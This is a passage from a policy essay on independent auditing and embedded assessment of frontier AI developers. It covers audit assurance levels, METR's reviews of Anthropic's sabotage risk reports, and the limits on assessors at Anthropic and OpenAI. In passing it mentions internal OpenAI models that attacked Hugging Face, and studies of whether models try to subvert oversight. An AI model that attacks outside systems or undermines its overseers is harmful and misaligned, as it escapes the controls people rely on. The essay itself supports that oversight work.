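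The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most when one part of a company is worse than the rest. Suppose a developer has 40 internal AI systems and one has no monitoring. Auditors who examine ten at random have a 25% chance of including that system, but if the developer picks the ten, it can leave that system out.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though large investments might make them possible in early 2027 and late 2027, respectively. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

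Their list of things a company might show its auditors includes items related to source code, such as system prompts, training procedures, monitoring tools and the policies that route a query to one model or another, but it has no separate entry for the code itself. At AAL-3, auditors could read any code, because they can examine any system. At lower levels, their access to code would depend on the agreement.

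The omission fits their main argument that auditors should assess the company as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", where an audit's findings are accurate for the part examined but misleading about the overall risk. For example, a company might protect its public product well but its model weights poorly, or change a filter after the auditors have tested it. The audit of pymetrics could be misread in a similar way, because a correctly coded fairness test did not guarantee fair results for every job.

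Still, source code probably deserves its own entry. People write much of the software that labels traffic, restricts agents and controls access to weights, so a code audit is good at finding its faults. An auditor who had seen every model's weights but not the monitors' code would have a large gap in the evidence.

### What METR's reviews changed

Before Anthropic gave METR's staff desks, it asked METR to review its risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the clearest record of such a review's effect. METR read the full report, asked for more evidence and interviewed employees. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, and some of these 12 were new. METR writes that Anthropic's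 published report had addressed many of the earlier problems.

On METR's advice, Anthropic also described some information it had withheld from the public version, including an estimate of how much training computation had grown. METR judged the redactions reasonable and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models was low. Its objections concerned the argument and the evidence, so the smaller number shows that the report improved, not that the models became safer.

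METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been low.

Two assessments that METR published about two weeks apart in autumn 2026 show the drawbacks that deeper access can have. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

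The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its assessors had much more access. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

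The November assessment is still the more valuable of the two because it answers a harder question with better evidence. But its readers have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree, because outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

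In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members computers and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from the outside evaluator METR employee-like access and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis", 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the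 consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the people who train and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
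- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

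According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these outsiders can get source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk with engineers, depending on the assessment. An embedded assessment can therefore include a code audit, although none of the four assessments has code as its main subject.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the pilot's terms and warns that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

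| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Attempts by models to subvert oversight, in training, tests and internal use | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
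| Redaction | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None announced beyond redaction | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the offer. Given the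 experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, it seems sensible to read a paid engineer's findings differently from an unpaid assessor's, even if both are honest.

The assessors at OpenAI can publish independently, but the company can ask them to wait. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company had set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, and if the delay is long, the company could replace the model before anyone reads the finding.

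### How the agreements compare with what researchers had asked for

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September, before either company had announced its terms. They want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to be told why if the company refuses a request. Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer should be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and serious concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

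Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close on access and continuity. It did less well on redaction, since the public version of METR's November assessment left out most of the best evidence. OpenAI's pilots fall further short, because they are temporary and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should at least show the gaps in its access. It also plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment.

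The escalation provisions in OpenAI's terms with Transluce are good. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company will know if Transluce finds something alarming that it can't publish.

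None of these pilots reaches AAL-3. The six-week pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes some of the internal material expected at AAL-2. METR's position at Anthropic lasts as long as a higher-level audit. However, six people cannot examine a whole company, and Anthropic can still decide what the public sees.

### The legal footing

Companies set up these arrangements voluntarily. Both Anthropic and OpenAI connect them with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged, as Anthropic puts it, to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording could cover both permanent access for METR and six weeks of access for Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the accord, but not Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

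Illinois' SB 315 goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. As in New York's hiring law, the company hires its own auditor. The law does not require the auditor to work inside the company, and a yearly audit can easily miss a model that the company trains, uses internally and replaces between audits.

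A compliance audit is also only as demanding as the rules and promises it checks. For example, a developer that promised only to "consider" outside testing could keep its promise without doing any. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to judge companies against industry standards and best practice as well as the companies' own commitments.

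California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The company writes the summary, but findings from an embedded assessor could make it more credible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Evaluators can do this remotely through an interface, without access to the company's staff or internal systems.

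### Dependence on the host

The harshest criticism of the arrangement at Anthropic came before it began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

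There is some evidence that METR is independent of the companies it assesses. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support and that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from a later assessment. It also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need a fee from any one company. But readers can't tell from published disagreements whether friendship led an assessor to overlook something else.

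The stronger objection is that the assessors lack a regulator's authority. Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors should eventually be able to take serious, unresolved concerns to a government body. They also mention that exit clauses could reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before the findings are released. Such clauses would repeat the problem in New York, where some employers paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

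### Too few qualified people

Few organisations can do this work, and METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a certain kind of fault, that kind of fault could go unnoticed at both companies. The overlap also has some advantage, because an assessor who has seen several companies can tell which practices are unusual. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

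The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed how limited outside assessors' capacity is. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more evaluators over time, and suggest standard contracts and shared methods to save effort. In the short run, though, assessors who work inside one company have less time for research and for testing other companies' models.

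Placing more outside assessors inside AI companies would not be enough. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would also let a second team check the first team's results, which almost nobody has done in AI auditing.

### Confidentiality

Assessors inside a company may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work. A competitor could profit from what they learn, and attackers may try to steal it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

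Working on site reduces these risks because the weights and code stay on the company's own machines. In American patent cases, courts similarly have experts read source code on secured computers without taking copies. Companies can also require a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that with strict enough rules, an assessor might pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to join a rival immediately.

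Companies also worry that a lawsuit could force the disclosure of an assessor's notes. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require the assessor to warn the company and ask the court for confidential treatment, but cannot remove the risk. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would give the public no assurance.

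### Narrow scope

Critics of OpenAI's pilots object mainly to their limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

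OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use a process to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

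A narrow scope has some merit. Apollo Research is testing four specific claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. These are much easier to check than a general assurance that OpenAI is safe, and a team of six has some hope of doing so in four months. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues write that employees may tell on-site assessors more in informal conversations than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks to a company's secrets, but it also lets assessors learn about problems that nobody has written down. Engineers may decide not to mention such problems if they have to go through the company first.

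The limit on publishing results about internal models may matter even more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, but it could not publish the result to warn other companies.
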